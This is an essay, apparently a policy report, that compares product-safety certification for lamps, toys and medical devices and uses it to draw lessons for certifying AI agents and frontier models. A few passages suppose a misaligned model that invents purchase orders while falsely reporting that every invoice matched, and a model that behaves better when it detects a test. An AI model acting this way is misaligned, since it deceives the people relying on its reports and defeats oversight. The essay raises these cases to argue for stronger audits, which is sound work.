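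### How a lamp gets its CE mark

The EU's Low Voltage Directive, which dates from 1973, covers most equipment that runs on 50 to 1,000 volts of alternating current. Under it, a lamp maker follows a procedure called internal production control, which involves no outside body.

The maker starts with a risk analysis, working out how the lamp could hurt someone, for example if a loose wire touched the metal base or the bulb scorched the shade. It then usually follows the harmonized standard for that type of lamp, which sets out the tests. One test uses a finger-shaped probe to check whether a user could touch a live part. A lamp that meets the standard gets the legal presumption of conformity. The maker can depart from the standard if it shows in another way that the lamp meets the directive's safety objectives. It can run all the tests in its own workshop.

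The maker puts the drawings, risk analysis and test results in a technical file and keeps it for ten years. It must also control production so that every lamp matches the file. It then signs the declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. DIGITALEUROPE (2018), a trade association for technology companies, describes the mark as a self-certification, though shoppers may think somebody else has tested the lamp.

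Once the lamp is on sale, a public market surveillance inspector can buy one, ask for the technical file, have a laboratory repeat the tests and order a recall. How often this happens depends on funding. According to *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010), a comparison of the two systems by OSHA, the US workplace regulator, most EU countries had fewer than ten inspectors enforcing the directive. Makers and importers did not have to register, so inspectors sometimes could not find out who was responsible for a faulty product. Since 2021 the EU has required most such goods to have a responsible business based in the EU.

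The European Commission warns that if a maker voluntarily pays for an outside certificate, that certificate has no value in market surveillance checks unless a specific law provides for it.

### How the same lamp reaches an American office

The American system began with fire insurers, who paid for the damage when early electrical wiring burned buildings down. In 1894 William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector from Boston, set up a small testing laboratory in Chicago with money from insurance associations. It grew into Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The insurers lost money on unsafe equipment and earned nothing from its sale, so their interests were close to those of a building's owner. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' money, which gave the laboratory a different incentive.

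UL could not order anyone to submit a product, but its approvals became important because other people insisted on them. Cities and states adopted the National Electrical Code, a set of wiring rules first published in 1897, and employed inspectors to enforce it. An inspector who finds an unapproved light fitting in a new building can refuse to pass the installation, and the electrician has to replace it.

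The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, added a national requirement that a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (NRTL) approve most electrical equipment used in workplaces. An NRTL is a private laboratory that OSHA has checked for competence and for independence from manufacturers and employers. UL is now one of several NRTLs.

A manufacturer seeking approval sends the laboratory a prototype or a typical unit. The laboratory tests it against the American safety standard for that product, or accepts tests from another laboratory it has vetted, which may belong to the manufacturer. If the unit passes, the laboratory lists the product and lets the manufacturer apply the laboratory's mark. Inspectors then visit each factory, usually two to four times a year, to check that new units still match the approved one. The laboratory also watches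 for counterfeits of its mark. OSHA audits every laboratory once a year.

OSHA regulates employers, so if an office uses an unapproved lamp, OSHA can penalize the company that runs the office. That gives the company a reason to buy approved lamps. The same arrangement could work for AI agents. If a regulator could fine a hospital group for using an uncertified invoice agent, the group would demand a certificate from the software firm, and the regulator would not have to pursue the firm itself, which may be in another country. OSHA makes an exception for equipment built for one customer, where the employer can rely on the manufacturer's own test data. Many agents are heavily customized, so a similar exception could cover much of the market.

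American rules for electrical goods are looser for homes than for offices. Among these goods, the CPSC, the consumer safety regulator, requires outside certification only for electric toys. It strongly recommends certification for the rest, and many retailers refuse to sell goods without it. An American kettle therefore tends to have an outside certificate, though often for commercial reasons.

### Why OSHA refused suppliers' declarations

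In 2007 and 2008 the European Commission asked the United States to accept manufacturers' declarations for low-risk electrical goods. It argued that compulsory laboratory approval added to exporters' costs and that Europeans were at least as safe from electrical accidents as Americans. OSHA published 45 questions in October 2008, received 74 responses, and refused the request in December 2010.

OSHA's main objection was that a European inspector may see a product only after it has hurt someone, while an American laboratory examines it before the first sale. OSHA also pointed out that European makers never have to prove they can run the tests properly, that they profit if the product passes, and that nobody inspects their factories several times a year.

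The cost to the government was another obstacle. OSHA, whose whole budget was $558 million, estimated that it would need about $360 million a year to police suppliers' declarations, compared with about $1 million to supervise the laboratories. These figures leave out what manufacturers pay the laboratories, so they are better evidence of who pays for each system than of which is cheaper. OSHA also lacked the legal power to recall or confiscate products, so a surveillance system would have had little force.

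The evidence on injuries was thin. In 2005, 0.46 of every 100,000 American private-sector workers missed three or more days of work after contact with the electric current of a machine, tool, appliance or light fixture. The nearest European figure, for electrical problems due to equipment failure, was 0.87. OSHA admitted that the two categories might not match and that neither counted injuries from substandard products separately. The authorities also collected their figures differently. The European rate was nearly twice the American one, but differences in reporting or in the wiring of buildings could account for the gap.

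The Commission claimed that only one electrical product had caused a fatal accident in the EU in ten years. The product was a steam iron that an outside laboratory had tested before the maker altered it during production. OSHA replied that the Commission had not explained which records it had searched. Both sides could cite the iron as evidence, since the outside test had not prevented the death, but a factory inspection might have caught the alteration.

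The testing laboratories supplied figures too. UL reported that 31 percent of appliances and 45 percent of lighting products failed when it first tested them, and estimated that without its testing, at least a fifth of the products it received would have gone on sale with faults. The Commission answered that a maker working without UL would also test its prototypes and fix them before sale. This objection is fair because a maker that has to use a laboratory may send in an unfinished design and rely on the laboratory to find the problems. But the Commission had no data showing that makers working without a laboratory find as many problems, and UL did not explain how it got its numbers.

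EC&M's *NEMA Position on SDoC Endorsed by OSHA* reports that the American electrical manufacturers' trade association applauded the refusal and that its head called the existing program efficient and cost-effective. The rejected route would have been cheaper for manufacturers, but the association's members had already adapted to the laboratories, and foreign competitors would probably have gained more from the change.

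OSHA's decision is weaker evidence for outside testing than it first appears. By law, OSHA needed substantial evidence that the new system would give workers a high degree of protection, so any doubt counted against the declarations. OSHA said it was not calling the European system deficient for Europe's purposes. Respondents agreed that nobody in Europe or America had data that could be used to compare the safety of equipment with and without outside approval.

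### What inspectors found in the shops

Good injury data is lacking, so the next best evidence comes from buying products and testing them. In 2006, European authorities began their first joint project of this kind, which tested 226 portable lamps. OSHA reports that 162 failed at least one technical requirement and that 74 of those had serious hazards. In a second project, only about one in six of 210 extension leads complied fully, and 58 percent were unsafe enough to justify a sales ban or a recall. Several respondents objected that the authorities had picked both products partly for their bad record, so the figures are weak evidence about electrical goods in general.

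The TIC Council, the international federation of companies that sell testing, inspection and certification, has run its own surveys. In 2022 its members bought 120 appliances in seven EU countries, including hair dryers, irons, toasters and battery chargers. According to Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), all of them had a CE mark but no sign of an outside assessment. A laboratory with no ties to the federation tested them against the safety clauses of the harmonized standards. It found that 85 failed and 28 had faults that could hospitalize someone, injure them permanently or start a fire.

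The samples were bought informally, although Nemko, itself a certifier, describes them as randomly selected. In Intertek's *15% increase in unsafe CE-marked products on the EU market since 2017* (2023), Fredrik Wennersten, an executive at another certifier, recalls going into four shops in northern Stockholm and buying 20 appliances. He also reports that the share with dangerous faults had risen from 17 percent in 2017 to 23 percent. That rise may be chance, because even a random sample of 120 products would have a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points either way.

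The sponsor would benefit if the EU made outside testing compulsory. BMTA's *Consumer Goods in the EU* reports that the federation's director general used the results to offer its members' expertise to European institutions. Using an independent laboratory makes it less likely that anyone skewed the test results, but the federation's members still chose which goods to buy. More seriously, the survey left out certified appliances, so it shows that many self-declared goods fail but not that certified ones fail less often. Testing another 120 appliances with certification marks, bought from the same shops, would have largely answered that question.

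Some regulators have tested goods that did need an outside check before sale. Australian and New Zealand regulators share a system for household electrical goods, the EESS, which sorts products into three levels. An accredited laboratory must test level 3 goods, according to EESS's *Testing and Testing Laboratories*. EESS's *Check Testing Report 2022-2023* (2026) records that when regulators bought 93 level 3 models and had them retested, 57 passed. All ten refrigerators passed and all ten pool chlorinators failed. None of the faults were in the most severe of five categories, though some of the chlorinators' faults were in the second most severe.

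In Europe, a notified body must examine the design of gas appliances before they go on sale. The European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026) reports that 54 of 74 barbecues, stoves and camping cookers failed. Of these, 23 failed because of missing documents or markings, and the other 31 performed badly in tests, for example by getting too hot.

| Goods | Check required before sale | Tested | Failed | Serious failures |
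|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable lamps, EU | Maker's declaration | 226 | 72% (technical requirements) | 33% had serious hazards |
| Extension leads, EU | Maker's declaration | 210 | About 83% | 58% justified a ban or recall |
| Small appliances, EU | Maker's declaration | 120 | 71% | 23% dangerous |
| Level 3 electrical goods, Australia and New Zealand | Accredited laboratory test | 93 | 39% | None in the top category |
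| Gas appliances, EU | Notified body's examination | 74 | 73% (42% on performance) | 7% high or serious risk, some cases still open |

Outside checks do not keep all faulty goods out of the shops, but serious failures were much rarer among the goods that needed one. That fits the idea that laboratories are good at stopping the worst products and less good at stopping those with minor failures. However, each survey covered different products, and each group of officials set its own threshold for a serious failure. The table is therefore mild evidence for outside testing, but it cannot be used to estimate how much such testing helps.

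### Toys before and after the 2008 law

American law had limited lead in toy paint since 1978, but in 2007 companies found that they had been selling toys with paint well over the limit. The importer RC2 recalled about 1.5 million Thomas & Friends wooden railway toys in June, and Mattel recalled nearly a million Fisher-Price toys in August. Mattel had its own laboratories and rules for its Chinese contractors. A French retailer uncovered part of Mattel's problem by having an outside laboratory test a shipment before accepting it.

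Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of August 2008. A company that makes or imports a product intended mainly for children of 12 or under must send samples to a CPSC-accepted laboratory for testing. The company then signs the certificate. It must repeat the tests periodically, in most cases at least once a year, and again after any material change. For other goods that fall under a CPSC safety rule, such as mattresses, the company can base the certificate on its own testing program. Many products fall under no such rule and need no certificate.

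The toy scheme resembles a compromise that the information technology industry later offered OSHA, in which an outside laboratory would run the tests and the manufacturer would certify the product. OSHA rejected this because it left out factory inspections, so nobody independent would check that later units matched the one the laboratory tested. The toy law relies on repeat tests instead of inspections. It also lets a manufacturer's own laboratory run the tests if the CPSC is satisfied that the company cannot put undue pressure on the laboratory. Mattel's laboratories were among the first to get this approval.

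The CPSC counted 172 toy recalls in the fiscal year that ended in September 2008, 50 in the next year and 34 in fiscal 2011. Outside testing doesn't explain this fall very well, because most of it came before most of the compulsory testing began. Compulsory outside tests for lead paint began with toys made in late December 2008, and tests for most of the wider toy safety standard began only with toys made after the end of 2011.

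The lead-paint tests may well have helped, since they began early and checked for the fault that had caused the scandal. But the 2008 law also raised the maximum penalty for a series of violations from under $2 million to $15 million. Retailers had started demanding their own tests, and the 2008 total was unusually high because companies were searching their stock for lead.

Recall counts are a poor measure because they rise when a regulator looks harder. *Safe at Home* (2024), by the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, counts 323 recall announcements for all consumer products in 2023, over 10 percent more than in 2022. The group complains that some dangerous products stay on sale for months or years because the CPSC cannot force a recall without a legal fight.

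Europe kept self-declaration for most toys. Under the 2009 toy directive, a notified body has to examine a toy if no harmonized standards cover all the relevant safety requirements, if the maker has not followed those standards in full, if the EU has published a standard with a restriction, or if the maker thinks the toy needs outside verification (Toy Industries of Europe, 2022). Because there is no agreed test for alignment, applying the same rule to it would send every AI agent to a notified body.

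An EU toy regulation adopted in 2025 applies from August 2030. It bans more chemicals and replaces the declaration of conformity with a digital product passport, which customs officers can check at the border. It still lets makers assess their own toys when harmonized standards cover the risks, so it does not require outside testing for all toys.

That choice makes sense if the main problem is sellers who ignore the rules. Toy Industries of Europe, the toy makers' association, reports in *The online toy safety gap* (2025) that 80 percent of the toys it examined from online marketplaces in 2024 were unsafe. Its members compete with these sellers, and its 2025 follow-up covered only unbranded toys and unknown brands. Still, a seller who already ignores the lead limit would probably also ignore a requirement for laboratory testing. In a separate statement, the association argues for better enforcement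 and tougher penalties instead of blanket new rules.

The European Commission seems to accept part of this argument. It plans to review its rules on standards, product marking and market surveillance together in a "European product act" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In September it was also considering a major overhaul of import controls (Euronews, *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products*, 2026).

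### A few large makers or many small ones

Nobody has separated the effect of outside testing from the effects of surveillance, liability and enforcement. An American lamp maker, for example, may have to satisfy a laboratory, a retailer and a local inspector, and may also face an injury lawsuit. *Product safety baseline compliance research*, from Britain's product safety regulator, OPSS, found a general absence of good national data on whether consumer products comply, so a comparison that isolates outside testing is unlikely soon. The most reasonable reading of the record is that a check before sale adds most where the maker has little to fear from regulators or courts afterward.

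OSHA's discussion of cars supports the same conclusion. American carmakers certify their own cars, and several respondents asked why makers of electrical goods could not do the same. OSHA replied that a small, stable group of well-known companies makes most cars, and that recalls cost them a great deal. Electrical goods come from a large and changing group of makers, many of them small and based abroad, who lose little by skipping a test and face little risk of punishment.

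By this reasoning, frontier labs resemble carmakers, and the firms that build agents on their models resemble lamp makers. The labs are few and easy to find, while a small agent builder could close after one bad month and leave nobody to sue. The record of ordinary products therefore supports outside checks on agents more strongly than on models, although Brundage and colleagues would start with the labs.

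Their priority is still defensible, because faults in cars are easier to notice than faults in models. When brakes fail, the crash is obvious to the police, the insurers and eventually the regulator, who can force a recall. If a misaligned model invents purchase orders and reports that every invoice matched, a lab's size and reputation will not reveal the fault.

Brundage and colleagues also complain that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products. The comparison holds for toys in America and gas stoves in Europe, but less well for lamps in Europe, which need no outside scrutiny before they go on sale.

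Both the European and the American systems rely on repeatable tests of products that stay the same, whoever does the checking. Even then, laboratories can disagree. EESS's *2020-2021 Check Testing Report* (2025), from the Australian and New Zealand regulators, describes inconsistencies in how laboratories applied the tests for battery chargers, and says some extension leads that had failed complied on a retest. If laboratories disagree about a lamp, a third can settle the question by testing another unit from the same production line. A lamp also reacts to a metal test probe as it would to a child's finger, whereas an AI model that can detect a test may behave differently once the test is over.

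## Evidence from medical devices: outside review that grows with risk

Device law in Europe and the United States sorts medical devices into classes by the harm they could do, and requires more outside checking in the higher classes. A heart valve gets more scrutiny than a sticking plaster because a faulty valve can kill. The EU's AI Act borrows this approach, which regulators have applied to medical devices for decades. In one European case, an outside certifier failed for years to notice a fraud involving a device in the highest-risk class.

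### How the classes work

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into four classes. Under Article 51, reproduced in MedDeviceGuide's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, a device's class depends on its intended purpose and inherent risks. The maker works out the class from published rules, but if its notified body disagrees, a national authority decides. The examples below follow those the European Commission (2012) gave when it first proposed the reform.

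| Class | Examples | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Sticking plasters, glasses | None for most devices |
| IIa | Tracheal tubes, dental fillings | Audit of the quality system, technical files for a sample of devices |
| IIb | X-ray machines, bone plates | The same with a larger sample, and every file for some implants |
| III | Heart valves, hip replacements, breast implants | Audit of the quality system, technical file for every device |

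A few class I devices need a limited check. If a dressing is sold sterile, for example, a notified body checks the sterilization and leaves the rest to the maker. In the higher classes, the notified body audits how the company designs its products, buys materials and handles complaints. It also reads technical files, which include clinical evidence, most of it from the maker. Article 52, in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, lets class III makers choose an alternative route in which the notified body examines and tests a specimen.

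In the United States, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews medical devices, which fall into three classes by risk. It exempts most class I devices, such as bandages, from review before sale. For most class II devices, such as infusion pumps, the maker must show through a procedure called 510(k) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This means that the two have the same intended use and that any differences in technology raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness. For class III devices, such as pacemakers, the FDA requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and works. Between 2008 and 2017 it approved an average of 31 devices a year this way and cleared 2,825 a year through 510(k), so even a well-funded government examiner gave its deepest review to only about 1 percent of these devices.

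Because the 510(k) route only requires each device to resemble an earlier one, small differences can add up until the newest device has little in common with the first. According to *From Registry to Reality*, a 2025 commentary on device registries, the Institute of Medicine called for the FDA to abandon the procedure because it could not assure safety and effectiveness. The commentary also criticizes class III approvals, which often rely on indirect measures of benefit and seldom on randomized, blinded trials. Under the EU Code of Practice's exemption for "similarly safe" models, a series of AI models could likewise drift far from the first model in the series.

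A good test of a graded scale would compare similar devices under different kinds of review. Comparing failures between classes doesn't work, because riskier devices get more scrutiny and also do more harm when they fail. The most serious type of recall affected 5.2 percent of the devices approved on clinical evidence and 0.8 percent of those cleared through 510(k), but a fault in a pacemaker is more dangerous than a fault in a thermometer.

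### Private reviewers in the American system

Since 1997, makers of simpler devices have been able to take a 510(k) file to an accredited private reviewer before it goes to the FDA. The reviewer applies the FDA's criteria and recommends clearance or refusal. The FDA then has 30 days to make the final decision. The program excludes class III devices, permanent implants and devices that keep patients alive.

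Few device makers use private reviewers, who handled 9.3 percent of submissions at their peak in 2008 and 2.4 percent in 2020. One reason is that FDA staff often repeated the private reviewer's work, which wiped out the time saved. In *Eliminating Routine FDA Re-Review of Third Party 510(k) Reviews*, a 2018 plan, the FDA attributed the repeated work partly to the law, which had admitted some complex devices ill-suited to the program. The plan also described advantages that FDA staff have over private reviewers. They can consult confidential databases that show where problems arose with earlier devices, and they get internal training and advice from experienced colleagues. The agency promised private reviewers better training but could not give them the confidential data. It set a goal that by late 2021 at least 85 percent of files would need no substantive second review.

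The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* has more recent figures, covering October 2022 to September 2025. In those three years, the FDA accepted 212 files from private reviewers, 135 of them from one firm, Regulatory Technology Services. The FDA received about 3,000 submissions a year in total. The private reviewers recommended clearance in all 194 files that reached a final outcome. The FDA cleared 170 of these and refused five. The other 19 ended without a decision, mostly because the maker withdrew.

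A reviewer could recommend clearance every time and still be rigorous, because a maker can correct its file before the reviewer sends it to the FDA, and a hopeless file may never be sent. The FDA also agreed with the reviewers in 97 percent of the cases it decided, although it asked for more information 48 times along the way. There is no figure for how many faults the private reviewers made companies fix, so nobody can tell how much the reviewers contributed.

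The FDA can withdraw a reviewer's accreditation if the reviewer breaks the program's rules or endangers public health. The FDA's *510(k) Third Party Performance Metrics and Accreditation Status* lists one withdrawal, that of Accelerated Device Approval Services in August 2021. The firm had misrepresented the identity, qualifications and signature of its final reviewer. The withdrawal came five months after the first formal notice.

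This is fairly close to what supporters of licensed AI examiners want, except that the government makes every final decision. It seems to work reasonably well for familiar devices, where a competent outsider can follow published criteria. Unfamiliar devices are harder to review because the reviewer needs to know how similar products have failed. A private AI tester who has worked with only one lab would also lack this knowledge, while an examiner who receives incident reports from every lab would know better what to look for.

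### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world, appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. The EU moved breast implants into class III in 2003, so TÜV Rheinland had to examine the design as well as audit the quality system. The design called for medical-grade silicone. But PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from low-grade industrial silicone, according to Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017).

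TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. The paperwork described the right gel, but the auditors never had an implant tested to see whether it matched, and they never inspected PIP's business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from the auditors.

The fraud came to light after French surgeons who used the implants reported that a growing number had ruptured. In March 2010 the French medicines agency inspected the factory, found the unapproved gel and stopped sales. By then hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. In December 2011 the French government advised the roughly 30,000 affected women in France to have theirs removed. A court in Marseille convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

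The FDA inspected the factory in 2000 and found serious manufacturing faults. Those faults concerned saline implants, so the inspection is only weak evidence that a state examiner would have caught the silicone fraud.

PIP had become insolvent, so some of the women sued the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received her implants in Germany in 2008, sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case* (2017). She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The German courts asked the EU court what a notified body must do.

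The court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take the steps needed to ensure that the manufacturer met its obligations (Scottish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who receive the device (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). It left national courts to decide whether those people could claim damages.

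National courts disagreed. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and in May 2021, after the French women had waited about a decade to learn whether the certifier owed them anything, the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

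Under the ruling, a certifier had a duty to investigate only once it saw evidence of a problem, which gave auditors an incentive to look at less. A contract for auditing a frontier lab could avoid this by listing the records the auditor must examine in every audit, even if nothing looks wrong.

Substituting an unapproved product for the approved one, as PIP did with its gel, would be easier to prevent in AI. An auditor can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the file that holds a model's weights, and the code changes if anyone alters a single number. Comparing it with the code for the model on the company's servers would reveal a substitution, provided the auditor can trust the record of what those servers run. The auditor can't check the model's conduct this way. PIP's employees had to hide the gel before an announced visit, but a model that can recognize a test might behave better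 during it without anyone at the lab knowing.

### Stricter audits and too few auditors

The European Commission responded in September 2013 by recommending that notified bodies visit factories unannounced at least once every three years. The regulation that followed made unannounced visits compulsory, but only once every five years. During these visits, auditors must test samples of the product or check the manufacturing process against the technical file. The regulation also requires annual routine audits and more clinical evidence from manufacturers, and it made every notified body reapply for designation under stricter rules.

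Europe had around 80 notified bodies in 2012, but only about 20 had been designated under the new regulation when it took effect in 2021. Thousands of existing devices needed new certificates from them. The queue became so long that in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. Until then, those devices could stay on sale with certificates issued under the old rules, which the PIP scandal had discredited.

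Gemmell (2026), in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, still blames backlogs on the shortage of notified bodies. She also describes high costs, unpredictable delays and rules that countries interpret differently. She works for InnoScot Health, which helps bring new medical products into use, so she sees the delays from the applicant's side.

On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed a revision. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists its main changes as lower classes for certain devices, an end to fixed five-year recertification, special routes for breakthrough devices and more predictable timetables for notified bodies. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 statement from the association of German technical inspection companies, warns that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced audits. The association, whose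 members include TÜV Rheinland, has a financial interest in audits. Its objection is still serious, because PIP had learned to handle announced visits.

The new approach would require notified bodies to concentrate on the riskiest products. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reported in August 2026 that their trade group had asked for access to Eudamed, the EU's device database, to make this possible. The request is reasonable because auditors who visit less often need better information about where to go.

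The European Parliament's health committee settled its position on simplifying medical device approval on December 3, 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband complained that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament plans to vote in December. Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a final text.

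AI regulators could easily repeat this sequence by requiring thorough outside assessment of every high-risk agent before there are enough assessors. They would soon have to choose between a long queue and an extended deadline. The EU's Code of Practice avoids the queue only by excusing developers who cannot find an evaluator.

### Approved first in Europe or first in the United States

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, BMJ, 2016) is the best-known comparison of the two systems. They identified 309 new heart, orthopedic and neurological devices that received the European CE mark between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

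The FDA had also approved 206 of the devices, 129 of them after Europe did and 77 before. The other 103 had only European approval, so Hwang and colleagues grouped them with the 129 as devices approved first in the EU. Of these 232 devices, 62 (27 percent) had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14 percent). After the researchers adjusted for time, type of device, regulatory route and company size, the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in the EU (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The size of the gap is quite uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

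The difference has other possible explanations besides better American review. Every device in the sample had a CE mark, so the 77 approved first in the United States had passed both systems by the time they went on sale in Europe. Use in American patients may also have exposed some faults before the European launch. A company with an unfinished or unusually risky design also had good reason to start in Europe, where approval was easier to get. Adjusting for company size does not remove this selection effect.

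The requirements also differed. For its strictest route, the FDA required evidence that a device was effective as a treatment, while a European notified body could accept evidence that it was safe and performed as the maker described. The study is reasonably good evidence that patients faced more faulty devices under Europe's lighter, faster system. But because the two systems applied different standards, it is weak evidence that a government examiner does better than a private one applying the same standard, which is the comparison that matters most for AI.

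Stricter review also came with longer delays. Devices that went through the FDA's strictest route were typically approved in the US about three years after Europe, compared with one month for 510(k) devices, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. Hwang told TCTMD that quick approval can be worthwhile for devices with a substantial benefit, but that regulators have to distinguish those from the rest. Regulators often had little published evidence for doing so, since results from the main trials appeared for only 37 of the 75 devices that the study counted as major innovations.

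Hwang also pointed to research by Matthew Grennan and colleagues suggesting that European doctors did some of the checking themselves. Devices approved before their clinical trials sold poorly in Europe until the trial results were available.

### What hospitals test and report

An infusion pump whose design a notified body has approved can still be damaged in delivery, so hospital engineers commonly check new equipment for electrical safety and correct operation before anyone uses it on a patient. For X-ray and radiotherapy machines, EU radiation protection law requires an acceptance test before first clinical use, then regular performance tests. The American hospital survey found that few buyers of AI models check them as systematically.

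An acceptance test can go wrong. In 2006 a hospital in Toulouse calibrated a new radiosurgery machine with an unsuitable detector and gave 145 patients the wrong dose over the following year. The manufacturer discovered the error when it compared the hospital's measurements with those from other sites. The hospital had only its own measurements, so it could not make that comparison. Similarly, a single user of an invoice agent may never see the agent's rarest errors.

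After hospitals accept a device, they supply evidence about it to everyone else. American hospitals must report a death that a device may have caused to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and a serious injury to the manufacturer within the same time. Manufacturers must also report to the FDA, usually within 30 days. In the EU, manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or ten if a patient dies. The EU regulation requires member states to encourage reports from hospitals and patients, and some countries make them compulsory for hospitals.

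These reports can reveal problems that approval missed. Zou, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, analyzed the FDA's database for Essure, a permanent contraception device that had been available since 2002. They found 4,994 eligible reports from the first ten months of 2018. Researchers cannot calculate a rate of harm from that number because many incidents go unreported, publicity and lawsuits prompt many additional reports, and the database does not record how many patients have had no trouble.

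Hospitals send in a lot of information but have historically received little about the evidence behind an approval. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review from 2012, describes how researchers asked manufacturers about 192 devices that were the subject of British safety alerts, including who had approved them and on what clinical data. They got answers for four. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (2025) quotes an email in which a notified body treated clinical data as commercially sensitive. A hospital could therefore know that someone had reviewed the evidence for a certificate, but be unable to see that evidence when deciding whether to trust it.

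Incident reporting would add little cost to any scheme for certifying agents, but it depends on someone noticing the incident. A surgeon can see a ruptured implant, whereas a purchase order invented by an agent looks real until someone searches for the original. A register of agent failures would therefore need random log checks as well as user complaints.

### Classes for agents, and the model underneath

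European device law already grades software by the harm it could cause if it is wrong. Software that informs a diagnosis or treatment is normally class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

Reviews of agents could follow a similar scale. A self-declaration could be enough for an agent that drafts answers about visiting hours. The invoice agent might need an outside audit of the software firm and a test on a sample of the agent's work, because its mistakes are costly but mostly recoverable. An agent that adjusted drug doses without a doctor's approval would need a full outside examination before use.

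The harm an agent could do also depends on its permissions. Medical device classes depend partly on how long a device stays in the body and how far it enters. For an agent, the closest equivalents are how long it can act without a person's approval and whether anyone can undo the result. An invoice agent that can change suppliers' bank details belongs in a higher class than one that can only read them. The class should also take into account any features that customers can switch on. Otherwise, the software firm could describe its agent as a drafting tool and let each hospital enable payments later.

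Grading by intended purpose is much harder for the underlying model, because a hospital may use the same model to write its newsletter, pay its invoices and rank its emergency patients. If regulators graded the model by its riskiest use, every frontier model would be in the top class and every substantial update might have to wait for review, although the FDA does let makers of some AI devices get planned changes approved in advance. Grading it by its most common use would leave the system that ranks patients dependent on a component that hardly anyone had examined.

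Device makers face a milder version of this problem when they buy silicone, computer chips or general-purpose software. The company that sells the finished device has to show that each part is suitable for it. A supplier that wants to keep its formula secret can give the details to the FDA in a "master file", which the device maker can then refer to in its application without reading it. A frontier lab could give an examiner its training records on similar terms, and the builders of high-risk agents could rely on the examiner's findings.

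Grading products one at a time still misses faults that they share. The hospital group's payment limits and staff checks cap its losses from wrong payments at €600,000, which would justify a fairly low class. But suppose 2,000 customers have the same limits and their agents all run on the same model. If an update makes the model invent purchase orders for all of them in the same week, their combined losses could reach €1.2 billion, even though no single agent would qualify for the top class. The model therefore needs its own grade, based on what it can do and how many agents depend on it.

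## Does it matter who chooses and pays the assessor?

A consultant whom the software firm hires and controls counts as a first party. Critics of current AI testing say that a company has much the same control over a tester it chooses and pays, because the tester knows the company can hire somebody else next year. They therefore consider the tester a first party in practice, even if the company never tells it what to write. Defenders reply that a tester has little to sell except its credibility and would be foolish to risk it for one client.

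### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on this disagreement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat has required many polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant picks and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gas, and report to the plant and the state regulator, which can fine or close a plant that exceeds the limits.

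Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Doing the work properly at a typical textile factory would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors presumably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the others with the old one. The new system had four parts:

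1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits, known as back-checks, to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

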